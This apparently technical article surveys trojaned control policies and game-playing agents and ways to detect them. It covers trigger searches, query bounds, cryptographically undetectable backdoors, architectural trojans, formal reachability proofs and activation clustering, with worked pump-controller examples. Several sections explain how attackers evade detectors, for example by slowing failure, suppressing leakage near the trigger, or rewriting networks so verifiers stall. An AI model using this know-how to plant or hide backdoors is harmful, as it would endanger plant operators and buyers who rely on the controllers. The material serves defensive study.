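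In most of the tests, the trigger was an opponent standing still. It cut the agent's win rate from 49.9% to 23.8% in a race between four-legged "ants", and from 47.1% to 9.9% in the same race between humanoids. Most of the humanoid races with a trigger ended in a tie, so the trojan usually stopped the agent from winning without making it lose. Longer triggers generally had a larger effect. In the ant race, the agent won 40.9% of games after a 5-step trigger, but only 5.0% after a 100-step trigger.

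*PolicyCleanse* starts from the observation that such an agent keeps losing reward for some time after the trigger, even if the opponent then does nothing. It holds the suspect agent's policy fixed and trains an opponent against it by reinforcement learning. In each round, the opponent acts for 10 steps against humanoids or 40 against ants, and earns the negative of the suspect's reward. It then stands still for 50 steps while the program adds up the suspect's reward. If that total is abnormally low, the opponent receives a bonus of 1,000, and otherwise it receives a penalty of 1,000.

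For ants, "abnormally low" means more than four scaled median absolute deviations below the median of 500 runs against an idle opponent. For humanoids, the suspect has to fall over. The program repeats the training with different random seeds, which change the starting conditions, and flags the suspect if any seed produces a successful opponent.

The tests covered 50 trojaned and 50 clean agents for each game and type of body. Over 500 seeds, the search succeeded within 2,000 training iterations on at least 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoids, and it found nothing in the clean agents. At 11.6%, a defender would need about 25 independent seeds for a 95% chance of at least one success, though most cases would need fewer. In a separate test on 50 trojaned agents, three seeds were enough to detect them all. Training for 2,500 iterations took about six hours on one graphics card.

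The clean agents were an imperfect comparison. All the trojaned agents were networks with memory that had learned by imitating recorded games. In the Run-To-Goal and You-Shall-Not-Pass games, the clean agents had no memory and were trained with reinforcement learning. An agent trained by imitation might be easier to topple even without a trojan, but the experiment did not include a clean agent trained that way.

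*PolicyCleanse* also describes an adaptive attack in which the trojaned agent fails more slowly, so that its reward doesn't fall far enough during the 50 steps to be detected. The attacker adjusts the speed of failure, runs the detector and tries again. After 10 to 13 rounds, the attack evaded detection in all four games, with one agent tested in each. But the trojan became less effective, and in three games the trigger barely raised the agent's failure rate above that of a clean agent. Slow failure is less of a drawback for the attacker in a plant, where draining a tank over an hour may do as much damage as draining it in a minute.

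### Searching a tree of possible moves

Chen and colleagues drop the trained opponent and search directly for a sequence of moves, using Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from board games. Each node of the tree is a state of the simulated game, and each branch is a move by the opponent. The program, Plan2Cleanse, repeats four steps:

1. It follows the tree down to a node that it has not fully explored.
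2. It picks a new move there. With a fixed probability, it draws the move from the whole range of possible moves. Otherwise it draws from the moves that are closer to the best one so far than to any other it has tried.
3. It simulates the suspect's response and continues the run to a fixed depth, 10 steps for humanoids and 60 for ants. The score is the negative of the suspect's reward, with later steps counting for less.
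4. It passes the score back up the tree, and each node keeps the highest score found below it.

Most tree searches average the scores in the last step. Keeping the highest score instead suits a search for trojans, which only needs to find one disastrous sequence. Finally, the program replays the best sequences to check that they work reliably.

The tests used races between ants and humanoids, and a simulated mobile network in which a trojaned controller assigns phones to base stations and sets their power. One malicious phone sends signals that make the controller disrupt another phone's connection. Chen and colleagues trained ten trojaned policies per environment and gave every method 500 seeds with up to 1,000 simulated episodes each. The table shows the share of seeds on which each method found a working trigger. The three network columns differ in how often the trojan responds to its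 trigger.

| Method | Ant | Humanoid | Network, high response | Network, moderate | Network, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.586 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| *PolicyCleanse* | 0.595 | 0.609 | 0.949 | 0.484 | 0.121 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.946 | 0.997 | 0.936 | 0.906 | 0.735 |

The tree search also needed fewer simulated steps, averaging 46 per trigger for humanoids, compared with 765 for *PolicyCleanse*. It found no trigger in clean policies. These rates are per seed, so a buyer who tries several seeds on each policy could catch a higher share of trojaned policies.

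A buyer could apply the method to the pump by treating inflow, heating and vibration as the opponent's moves. Ten seconds is too short to warm a tank of water, so the buyer would have to start the search from many plant states, which the method allows because any state can be the root of the tree. The buyer would also have to change the score, because leaving the valve open for one second hardly affects the return. Chen and colleagues allow the defender to replace the reward with a rule about specific undesirable events, and the robustness value of the pump's requirement could serve as that rule.

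### How far trojans leak around their triggers

Both methods still need a score that improves as the search approaches the trigger. If every move scores the same, the "best so far" is arbitrary and the tree grows almost at random. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss rare triggers, and recommend repeating it with more seeds. Even so, it succeeded on most seeds, probably because a network with a trained trojan also tends to respond to inputs that resemble the trigger. This happens because the network learns a smooth function from a limited number of examples.

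The random-moves row of the table is the best evidence for this. Random moves set off the trojan on 59% of seeds. The ant takes 8 joint commands per step, so a 60-step sequence contains 480 numbers, and random moves would almost never set off a trojan that needed a near-exact match. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the ant's limited range of movement, which makes accidental triggering more likely. *PolicyCleanse* reports that trojaned humanoids in the Sumo game often fell in response to any unusual movement, including those of an untrained opponent.

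The recovered triggers are also only rough copies. For humanoids, the sequences found by the tree search were an average distance of 2.5 from the planted trigger, compared with 3.7 for ordinary moves. The agent still responded to these inexact sequences.

The pump trojan would be much easier to find if it partly activated near its trigger. Suppose the valve begins to open when the temperature and vibration are within 0.10 of their trigger bands. The range that affects the valve then grows from 2% to 12% of the scale for each variable, and one run in 69 shows some effect. The chance that 300 runs include at least one such run rises from 11% to about 99%. The optimiser could then follow the increasing effect to the full trigger.

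An attacker has good reason to prevent this leakage. If the level's band leaked by the same amount, uniform and independent readings would produce a partial response about every ten minutes in service, compared with a full one every 35 hours, and operators would probably notice. The attacker can avoid this by training the network to behave normally just outside the bands, though this takes more training. Attackers have less reason to do so with a game-playing agent, because opponents rarely stand still in the middle of a race. The leakage measured in these games may therefore be greater than a defender would find in a plant.

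The argument from smoothness also assumes that the whole policy is a trained network. Wang and colleagues considered a policy with an explicit "if triggered" branch but rejected it because a user could spot the branch in the program. A buyer with only an online interface cannot inspect the program, and such a branch can make the policy's actions change abruptly when the trigger condition is met.

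In the network results, as the trojan's response became rarer, the tree search's success rate fell from 0.936 to 0.735, and that of *PolicyCleanse* fell from 0.949 to 0.121. A detector's success can therefore depend heavily on the trojans chosen for the test. A rare response is a somewhat different difficulty from a narrow trigger, because a trojan may respond to a wide range of inputs but only occasionally.

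### Telling a trojan from an ordinary fault

A violation proves that the controller is unsafe, which may be enough for the buyer to reject it, but not that anyone planted the fault. No one had planted a fault in the controllers that Song and colleagues and Shi and colleagues broke. Honestly trained game agents have weaknesses too. Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that could quickly beat a given agent, and the *BACKDOORL* attack builds on that work. The clean agents in the tests of *PolicyCleanse* did not fail in this way, but the search gave the opponent only 10 or 40 steps to act.

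An ordinary fault can also keep the search from finding a trojan. In 50 attempts on the self-driving task, PSY-TaLiRo found only runs in which the car's heading went out of bounds, and missed the runs in which the car strayed too far from the centre of the road. Synthify found both kinds because it searched for them separately. Searching separately doesn't help when the fault and the trojan break the same requirement.

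Suppose the vendor had also tuned the pump controller badly, with a gain of 9 instead of 5. At a level of 0.59, the valve would reach 0.81 without any trigger, and the search would stop there with a robustness value of −0.01. The violation would be real, but bad tuning would have caused it, and the search could have found it without varying the temperature or the vibration. To have any chance of finding the trojan, the defender would have to search again with a higher valve limit, such as 0.95, which the badly tuned controller stays below at levels under 0.6.

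## What queries alone can establish about a vendor's controller

A buyer who cannot look inside the vendor's controller can test it by sending it randomly chosen readings. If every action looks right, the buyer can use simple probability to put an upper limit on how common the trigger is.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the buyer draws N sets of readings independently from some distribution and finds nothing wrong with any of the controller's answers. Let p be the probability that a set drawn this way lies in the trigger region. The chance that all N sets miss the region is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this chance is below 5% whenever p is above about 3/N. The buyer can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N. The 95% means that a controller with a higher p would fail this test at least 95% of the time, not that this controller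 has a 95% chance of being clean.

Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million clean queries, or a little over eight hours at 100 queries a second. But a controller that acts once a second could still take a triggered step every 11.6 days on average. To rule out an average of more than one a year, the buyer would need about 95 million clean queries.

The pump trojan from the earlier sections occupies one part in 125,000 of the input space, so 375,000 uniform queries would have a 95% chance of hitting it. A fourth band of the same width would raise the number to about 19 million. If all ten readings had such bands, the test would take about 9,000 years at a million queries a second.

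The calculation assumes that the buyer can recognise a wrong action, either from a rule such as the pump's requirement or by comparing it with a reference controller's action. It also assumes that the queries are independent. An hour of plant logs contains 3,600 sets of readings, but they change slowly, so they count as far fewer independent queries.

The limit also applies only to the distribution that the buyer tested. If the buyer took the readings from winter logs in which the water temperature never rose above 0.25, a million clean answers would not rule out a trigger at 0.32, which an attacker can reach by waiting for summer or heating the water. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* about a bank that buys a loan classifier. Random spot checks miss bad behaviour on inputs that are rare in the test data.

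### Covering the input space with a grid

To learn something about every input, the buyer needs to know a limit on how sharply the output can change between queried inputs. Suppose changing every reading by at most r changes the valve position by at most Lr, for a constant L that the buyer knows. The buyer can then divide each sensor's range into intervals of width h and query the centre of every cell. Each reading in a cell is within h/2 of its value at the centre, so each answer gives the valve position throughout its cell to within Lh/2.

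For the clean pump rule, 5 × (level − 0.5), L is 5. Determining the valve position to within 0.25 requires h = 0.1, or 20 intervals per sensor. That takes 20 queries for one sensor, 400 for two and 8,000 for three. The pump's ten sensors would require 20¹⁰ queries, about 10 trillion, which would take about four months at a million queries a second. In general, determining the output to within ε with d sensors requires (L/ε)^d queries when each sensor's range runs from −1 to 1.

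Choosing the query points more cleverly would not avoid this growth. With fewer queries than cells, at least one cell would contain no query. An otherwise flat controller could then deviate by up to 0.25 at the centre of that cell, stay within the limit, and still match a completely flat controller at every point the buyer queried.

The limit on the slope, L, is more useful than the grid. If the buyer knew that L was 5, they could rule out the pump trojan, whose slope reaches 80, without using the grid. But queries cannot establish L, because the function may be steepest between the queried points. The buyer would need the weights to calculate L, and a vendor who would hide a trojan could also lie about L.

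### Triggers that queries cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can plant a trojan that no feasible set of queries will reveal. In their definition, the attacker trains a model and keeps a secret key that lets them change any input slightly so that the model gives the wrong output. The trojan is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell such models from honestly trained ones with more than a negligible advantage.

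The construction for query access uses digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the private key is infeasible. The trojaned model treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model returns the attacker's output. Otherwise it passes the input to the honest model. To find any input on which the two models differ, the buyer would have to forge a signature. Seeing earlier triggered inputs does not help the buyer make a new one.

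This construction works with any training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. Most of cryptography relies on the same assumption. The result also applies to searches through simulated runs, such as *Plan2Cleanse*, because they consist of queries.

The result for buyers who can see the weights is narrower, covering networks with one hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and then keeps fixed. The attacker draws them from a distribution with a hidden periodic pattern and does the rest of the training honestly. When the hidden units compute cosines, detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction for ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, assumes that a different statistical problem is hard. Training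 adjusts every layer of most control policies, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept for that case.

The query result also holds for continuous outputs, because its proof covers a model whose output lies between −1 and 1. A valid signature sets the output to exactly 1 or −1, which for the pump means fully open or fully shut. The proof for visible weights concerns a two-class classifier, but according to a footnote, the same network could return a continuous value. The trigger would then roughly reverse the sign of the output, so the attacker could not choose the valve position freely. Reversing a level controller is still dangerous, because the valve would close as the tank filled.

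The input must also be long enough to hold a signature. Ten readings from 12-bit sensors contain 120 bits, while widely used signatures take 512. A fixed secret combination of ten exact values would fit, and the buyer would be very unlikely to guess it, but anyone who recorded it once could reuse it. With either a signature or a fixed combination, the attacker would have to write exact digital values into the controller's input, because ordinary sensor noise would alter them. The cryptographic result is therefore more worrying for a controller that reads a camera or long network messages than for one with ten analogue sensors.

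### Removing a trojan without finding it

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also propose a defence, randomized smoothing, that does not depend on detection. The buyer makes several copies of each input, adds random noise to each copy, and averages the controller's outputs. Suppose the pump's buyer adds noise of up to 0.2 in either direction to every reading. Even at the centre of the trigger region, only about one noisy copy in 1,000 has all three readings inside their bands, so the trojan hardly changes the average.

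Smoothing works only if the noise is large compared with the trigger region. An attacker who expects smoothing could widen the band on each reading to 0.4. If the trigger used three readings, it would then occur by chance about every two minutes, and operators would notice. If it used all ten, it would occur by chance about once in 113 days and still survive the smoothing.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids this weakness by querying the model far from the suspicious input. The method assumes that the correct output is close to a linear function of the inputs and that the model is accurate on most inputs. It picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input, fits a straight line to the model's outputs at those points, and extends it to the suspicious input. It repeats this and takes the median as its estimate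 of the correct output. Each query on its own is uniformly distributed over the normal inputs, so a small corrupted region rarely affects the outputs.

The guarantee requires the delivered controller to match a linear formula closely. With n inputs, limiting the error in the result to δ requires a match to within δ/(20n) on most of the original inputs. For ten readings and a valve accurate to 0.1, the controller would have to match the formula to within 0.0005. A version for polynomials amplifies errors much more as the degree rises.

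The clean pump controller meets the assumption only in part of its range, because its valve reaches its limits at levels of 0.3 and 0.7. Within the linear part, the method would remove the trojan, but it could also remove the pump's pressure safety function, because both are rare departures from a simple rule. A buyer who was sure the right controller was linear could determine it from eleven suitable examples of correct actions, and would hardly need the vendor's network.

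A more recent reply, Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), concerns attackers who can only poison training data. It argues that if the trigger condition enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the attacker's training procedure is a way to learn that condition. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same procedure to reconstruct the condition. Experiments on four language models were consistent with the theory. The buyer cannot use this result to determine whether a trojan exists or where to find triggered examples, and a dishonest vendor can bypass it by editing the weights or the program directly.

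### Trojans beside the trained network

A vendor can add a trojan to a controller without changing the controller's weights. In *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026) attach a second, smaller network to the controller of a simulated two-wheeled robot. Both networks receive the robot's position, heading and target. The main network returns two wheel speeds, and the second returns one number, m, that multiplies both speeds. Normally m is close to 1. When the robot is inside a 20 × 20 cm square around the charging station, m changes to 0, which stops the robot, or to 10, which makes it lurch forward.

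In the simulations, the trojan that stops the robot produced 90% of the maximum possible change in m inside the square and 1% outside it. The version that speeds the robot up produced 93% inside and 3% outside. In that version m ranges from 1 to 10, so m was off by about 0.3 on average outside the square, which a careful buyer might notice.

This robot enters the square whenever it recharges, so an acceptance test that included one recharge would activate the trojan. Random queries would also find the trigger quickly. On a 4 × 4 m floor, the square covers 1/400 of the area, so 1,200 random positions would have a 95% chance of including at least one inside the square. Younesi and colleagues expect such triggers to be hard to catch in standard tests, but they did not test a detector. A trigger that also required a particular heading and target would be much harder to find.

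Guo and Huang use an even simpler design, in which a coded "if" condition switches from the clean policy to a separate harmful one. In four two-player games with continuous joint commands, *PolicyCleanse* averaged an AUROC of 0.718 against trained trojans and 0.503 against coded ones. In three Atari games, Neural Cleanse scored 0.714 against trained trojans, and a version that needs only queries scored 0.500 against coded ones. Guo and Huang adapted these methods to judge single time steps, so the figures are not detection rates for whole policies. Their own step-by-step monitor, *PolicyGuard*, scored 0.878 against the coded trojans in the two-player games.

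They attribute the failures to the switch not being learned, which leaves optimisation no signal to follow. Unlike most trained trojans, a coded condition may produce no response to inputs that almost satisfy it. In that case, optimisation has no advantage over random queries, and the 3/N calculation describes the buyer's chances.

### What the delivered file adds

A query reveals a coded condition only if its input satisfies that condition, but the condition is in the delivered file even if no one triggers it. In the robot's controller, an inspector would see a second branch that takes the same five inputs as the main network and multiplies both wheel speeds. The branch has about 4,600 parameters, compared with 100,000 in the main network, and would be just as visible if the trigger region were a millimetre wide.

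Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, recommend keeping a specification of the intended architecture and automatically comparing the exported model with it. Extra layers, unexpected switches and custom operations are suspicious. The comparison must use the exported file because a compromised compiler can add a branch that is not in the source code. Childress and colleagues warn that this kind of inspection often misses logic spread across many parts of a network.

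It can also miss a trojan in the code that runs the network. In *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy and Bros, 2024), the trojan is a checksum test inside the activation function, the calculation that each unit applies to its input. The simulation trains a clean network, saves its weights, swaps in the altered function and reloads the weights. The change takes only a few lines of code. It leaves the weights and the diagram of layers and connections the same, so a buyer who received only those would see nothing wrong.

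For a small controller, the buyer can ask for the weights as plain tables of numbers and a full description of the layers, then rebuild the controller in its own code. This is little work for the robot's main network, which has only four layers and standard activation functions. The rebuilt controller would not contain any side network, altered activation function or "if" condition missing from the description. It should produce the same outputs as the vendor's controller on ordinary inputs, and the buyer should ask the vendor to explain any difference.

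A trojan in the weights themselves would survive this. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that ordinary network layers can carry out the signature check, so a vendor could build it into the main network. For their trojan in the random weights, they suggest that the buyer supply the random numbers for training. The buyer would then need either a way to verify that the vendor used them or access to the training code to repeat the run. The buyer would also need to inspect the software components the code relies on, since *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* describes a compromised component that plants the trojan again each time someone retrains the policy.

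## What a formal safety proof says about a trojan

A buyer who has the controller's weights and equations for the plant can go beyond testing and try to prove that the plant never enters a dangerous state. The standard method, reachability analysis, follows a whole range of states at once, whereas a simulation follows one run. It computes a reachable set, which contains every state that the controlled system can enter within a given time. If the set contains no dangerous state, every run that fits the model is safe during that time, including runs with a trigger.

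### Two steps by hand

The clean pump rule, 5 × (level − 0.5) with limits at −1 and 1, is equivalent to a small neural network with two ReLU units:

valve = −1 + ReLU(5 × level − 1.5) − ReLU(5 × level − 3.5)

Suppose the inflow is steady and exactly balances the outflow when the valve is at 0. A simple model of the tank is then

next level = level − 0.01 × valve

with one step per second. If the level starts anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the analysis runs as follows:

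1. It bounds the network's output over the starting range. The first unit receives between 0.5 and 1.5 and passes it on. The second receives between −1.5 and −0.5 and outputs 0. The valve is therefore between −0.5 and 0.5.
2. It bounds the next level. The lowest possible value is 0.4 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.395, and the highest is 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.605.
3. It repeats both calculations from the new range. The valve is now between −0.525 and 0.525, and the level after two seconds is between 0.38975 and 0.61025.

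The computed range grows even though the real one shrinks. Substituting the valve rule into the tank model gives next level = 0.95 × level + 0.025, so after two seconds the real level is between 0.40975 and 0.59025. The calculation overestimates the range because it combines the lowest level with the most open valve, which this controller never does. Each step then starts from the previous step's overestimate. Suppose the level scale covers 0 to 3.2 metres and the level must stay between 1 and 3 metres, or −0.375 and 0.875 on the scale. The computed range passes the upper limit after 32 seconds, although the real level never leaves its starting range.

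One remedy is to keep track of how the valve depends on the level, as the substitution did. For larger networks, tools bound the output between two simple functions of the inputs. Another remedy is to split the range. If the level starts in the lower half, 0.4 to 0.5, the valve is between −0.5 and 0, and the next level is between 0.4 and 0.505. If it starts in the upper half, the next level is between 0.495 and 0.6. Both results fit inside the original range, so the same argument applies every second, and the level stays between 0.4 and 0.6 forever. A range that the system cannot leave is called an invariant set.

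### What current tools can handle

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a yearly competition for tools that analyse a neural controller together with its plant. Four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, attempted 12 continuous-control benchmarks. The controllers had at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and 6 outputs. The table shows how long each tool took to complete a proof, except for immrax, which models the control loop differently.

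| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | no proof | not reported | no proof |

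The number of state variables is a poor predictor of how hard a proof will be. CORA handled the 12-variable quadrotor in half a minute, but on the 4-variable docking task the reachable set it computed grew far too large, even though the simulated runs looked stable. CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 boxes. Frequent control steps also make a proof harder. The cart-pole controller acts 50 times a second for ten seconds, and only CORA completed a proof, after shrinking every starting range to 40% of its original width. A ten-minute run of the pump has 600 control steps, more than any of these benchmarks, so a buyer would do better to look for an invariant set.

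Tools that check a network without a plant can handle much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists networks ranging from 100 parameters to 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. But the largest network is an image classifier, and the questions about it concern changes to particular images. The benchmark closest to the buyer's problem is cersyve, where a tool must determine, for the whole bounded state space, whether a control system has an invariant set that satisfies its safety constraints. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and its tasks have two to six state variables. The pump has ten readings, which is somewhat beyond that range.

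### What a finished proof rules out

The invariant-set proof also works for the trojaned pump controller. It allows any water temperature and vibration, and assumes that the outlet pressure stays below the limit at which the safety function opens the valve. In the lower half of the level range, the trojan is never active, so the proof is unchanged. In the upper half, the valve can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the next level is between 0.49 and 0.6, so the level still cannot leave its range. The buyer has shown that no trigger can drain or overfill the tank, but has not determined whether the controller contains a trojan.

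A formal safety proof also covers the signature-based trojans of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, which no feasible set of queries can reveal. If a valid signature in the inputs makes the policy violate the safety requirement, the requirement does not hold, so a correctly working verifier cannot prove it. Finding the violation would require forging a signature, so in practice the verifier would run out of time and return "unknown", leaving the trojan undetected.

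A buyer should therefore not accept "unknown" as a pass, although networks without trojans can also produce this result if they are large or hard to verify. Relusplitter, a VNN-COMP benchmark designed to give verifiers harder tests, rewrites networks into equivalent ones on which the same property is harder to prove. A dishonest vendor could use the same idea to keep the buyer's verifier from finishing. The buyer can reasonably ask for a network trained to be easier to verify. In the navigation benchmark, training the controller on sets of uncertain states cut CORA's proof time from 412 seconds to 2.3.

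### Where the guarantee stops

A proof covers only the harm the requirement describes. Suppose a different trojan in the pump controller activates whenever the water temperature is between 0.30 and 0.34, and raises the controller's gain from 5 to 1,000. If the level is slightly above 0.5, the valve opens fully, and a second later the level is slightly below 0.5. The valve then shuts, the level rises again, and the cycle repeats. The level moves up and down by only 0.01, or 1.6 centimetres.

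The proof still succeeds. In the lower half of the range, the valve is between −1 and 0, so the next level is between 0.4 and 0.51. In the upper half, the valve is between 0 and 1, so the next level is between 0.49 and 0.6. The level provably stays between 2.24 and 2.56 metres, well inside the required 1 to 3 metres. But the valve opens and shuts 43,200 times a day. If it was built to last a million cycles, it will wear out after 23 days at this temperature. The trojan stays active because the valve does not affect the water temperature.

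A second requirement, that the valve never moves by more than 0.1 in a second, would expose this trojan. The clean controller moves the valve by at most 0.025 per second in this range, while the trojaned one moves it by 2. To check this requirement, the buyer would have to add the previous valve position to the model and, more importantly, think of valve wear. Similarly, one version of the trojan in the robot controller of Younesi and colleagues stops the robot near the charging station, and a stopped robot satisfies any requirement not to drive into things.

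The proof also covers only the readings and starting states that the buyer included. A trigger at a temperature reading of 1.7 lies outside the pump proof, though a range check in front of the controller would block it. It is harder to compensate for a restricted set of starting states. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor's requirement only after shrinking the starting range of six variables to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. The ARCH-COMP benchmarks also assume that the controller receives the plant's true state. An attacker who falsifies the level reading breaks that assumption, even if the false value is within the normal range. The buyer can allow for limited tampering by letting each reading differ from the true value by up to a fixed amount, but this widens the bounds.

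The plant may also differ from its model. If heavy rain raises the pump's level by an extra 0.006 per second, the level settles at 0.62 under the clean controller, outside the proven range. Small modelling choices can change whether a controller passes. In ARCH-COMP's single-pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its torque every 0.05 seconds, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that it meets the requirement. immrax instead modelled the same controller as acting continuously and found a run in which it fails. A buyer who takes the plant's equations from the vendor also lets a dishonest vendor choose a model in which the trojan does no harm.

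Leaving inputs out of the model can hide a trojan. Since the tank model involves only the level and the valve, the buyer might fix the temperature at 0.20 and the vibration at −0.20 to save time. The tool could then prove that the original trojaned controller keeps the valve below 0.8 whenever the level is below 0.6, which is false. Letting both readings vary over their full ranges avoids this. The ARCH-COMP benchmarks assume a feedforward network, which has no memory. If a controller does have memory, its action also depends on earlier readings, so the buyer would have to include the memory in the state and bound it at every step.

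Finally, the proof covers only the network that the buyer gave to the tool, not a different file that the vendor installs later or extra code that runs alongside the network. A proof about exact arithmetic may also fail to hold for the rounded arithmetic of a deployed controller, as *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) and *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) both show.

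Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026 gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid example. α,β-CROWN did so once, and a new tool called Agate did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug. It is sensible to run a second tool as a precaution. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108 questions with no recorded errors. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

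### Using a failed proof to find the trigger

Verification can also help a buyer look for a trojan directly. If the buyer has a reference controller for the same plant, the tool can try to prove that the vendor's controller never differs from it by more than a set amount. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark of this kind, LinearizeNN. Its network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, using two readings of the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. For each region of inputs x, the tool has to prove that

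Ax + b + l ≤ π(x) ≤ Ax + b + u

where A and b define a linear reference, and l and u set the edges of a band around it. For the pump, the buyer could use 5 × (level − 0.5) as the reference and allow a difference of 0.1, for levels between 0.3 and 0.7 and outlet pressures below the limit. The trojaned controller breaks this requirement by a wide margin. At a level of 0.55, the reference sets the valve to 0.25, and the trojan sets it to 1.

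Most leading tools search for such a violation by branch and bound. Such a tool first bounds the difference over the whole input range. If the bounds are too wide to prove the claim, it tests individual inputs, and if none violates the claim, it cuts the range in two. It discards any part where the bounds prove the claim and keeps cutting the rest. The pump trigger occupies one part in 125,000 of the full input range, and 17 halvings produce pieces of about that size, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072.

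This gives verification an advantage over falsification, which had no slope to follow towards such a narrow trigger. Any piece that contains part of the trigger must have bounds that include a fully open valve, so the tool cannot discard it, however normal individual tests look. But loose bounds also prevent the tool from discarding clean pieces. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows as fast as the grid of queries did, and the tool runs out of time. Even then, the buyer learns which pieces remain unresolved and can concentrate simulated runs on them.

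VNN-COMP's SoundnessBench gives some idea of how verifiers handle hidden violations. It contains networks built to have counterexamples that standard search methods have difficulty finding, and it tests whether any verifier wrongly reports a proof. The networks are synthetic and are not connected to a plant. None of the 12 closed-loop benchmarks in ARCH-COMP contains a deliberately inserted trojan, so there is no comparable test for controllers.

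A counterexample may reveal a safety function or an honest mistake instead of a trojan. The whole set of counterexamples would help to tell these apart. Kaulen and colleagues report that one tool, NNV, can compute this set when an exact analysis is feasible. For the pump trojan, the set would be a small box in level, temperature and vibration that extends across all values of the other seven readings. For a pressure safety function, it would contain everything above a certain pressure. An engineer could easily explain the pressure threshold but would have trouble finding a hydraulic reason for the box.

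A more specific question is whether one trigger works across many inputs. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, studied this for networks that recognise handwritten digits. Their program draws five images at random and tries to prove that no single patch of a given size can force all five to the attacker's label. If some patch worked on 90% of images, it would work on all five in 59% of draws (0.9⁵), so the proof could succeed in at most 41%. If the proof succeeds clearly more often than that, the program reports that no such patch exists. On one example network, 95 draws were enough for most labels, and the slowest label needed 188. Pham and Sun verified most of their clean networks, but found working triggers in some networks that they had trained without a trojan.

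Deciding whether a trigger exists is harder in theory than deciding whether a network can violate a requirement. Sasaki and colleagues note that the ordinary verification problem is NP-complete. Finding a violation may take very long, but checking one takes only a single run of the network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that the trigger question for ReLU networks is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a class that theorists believe to be harder than NP. Even checking a proposed trigger is difficult, because the trigger has to work for every possible value of the other inputs.

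Pham and Sun had to ask the harder question, whether the same trigger works on multiple images, because a small patch can often change the label of any one image, even in a clean network. A pump buyer can usually ask the easier question, whether a trigger works on a single set of readings. If the valve opens fully at a level of 0.57 and a safe outlet pressure, the controller is faulty, whether or not the same trigger works when the other readings change.

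## Traces in activations and weights

A verifier bounds the possible outputs of a network's hidden units, called activations, over a whole range of readings. Recording the activations on particular readings takes much less computation. A trojaned network has to distinguish triggered readings from ordinary ones somewhere between its inputs and its output, so some activations should differ when the trigger is present. The delivered network must also contain the weights that cause this difference. A defender who looks for these traces needs access to the weights, but not a model of the plant, a safety requirement or a guess at the target action.

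### Sorting samples by their activations

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two methods from image classification, pick triggered samples out of a dataset, so they can only work if the dataset contains some. Someone who trains a network on poisoned third-party data has such a dataset, but the buyer of a finished controller usually has only the plant's own logs, in which the trigger may never have occurred.

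Activation clustering has four steps:

1. The defender feeds every sample through the network and records the outputs of the last hidden layer. If that layer has 256 units, each sample becomes a list of 256 numbers.
2. A program reduces each list to a few numbers that keep most of the variation between samples. Gong and colleagues reduce it to three.
3. The k-means algorithm splits the samples into two clusters. It assigns each sample to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats.
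4. The defender tests whether the split looks suspicious. Gong and colleagues flag a cluster that holds less than 35% of the samples. Wang and colleagues use the silhouette score. For each sample, this compares the average distance a to the rest of its own cluster with the average distance b to the other cluster, as (b − a)/max(a, b), and then averages the results. A score near 1 means two tight clusters that are far apart.

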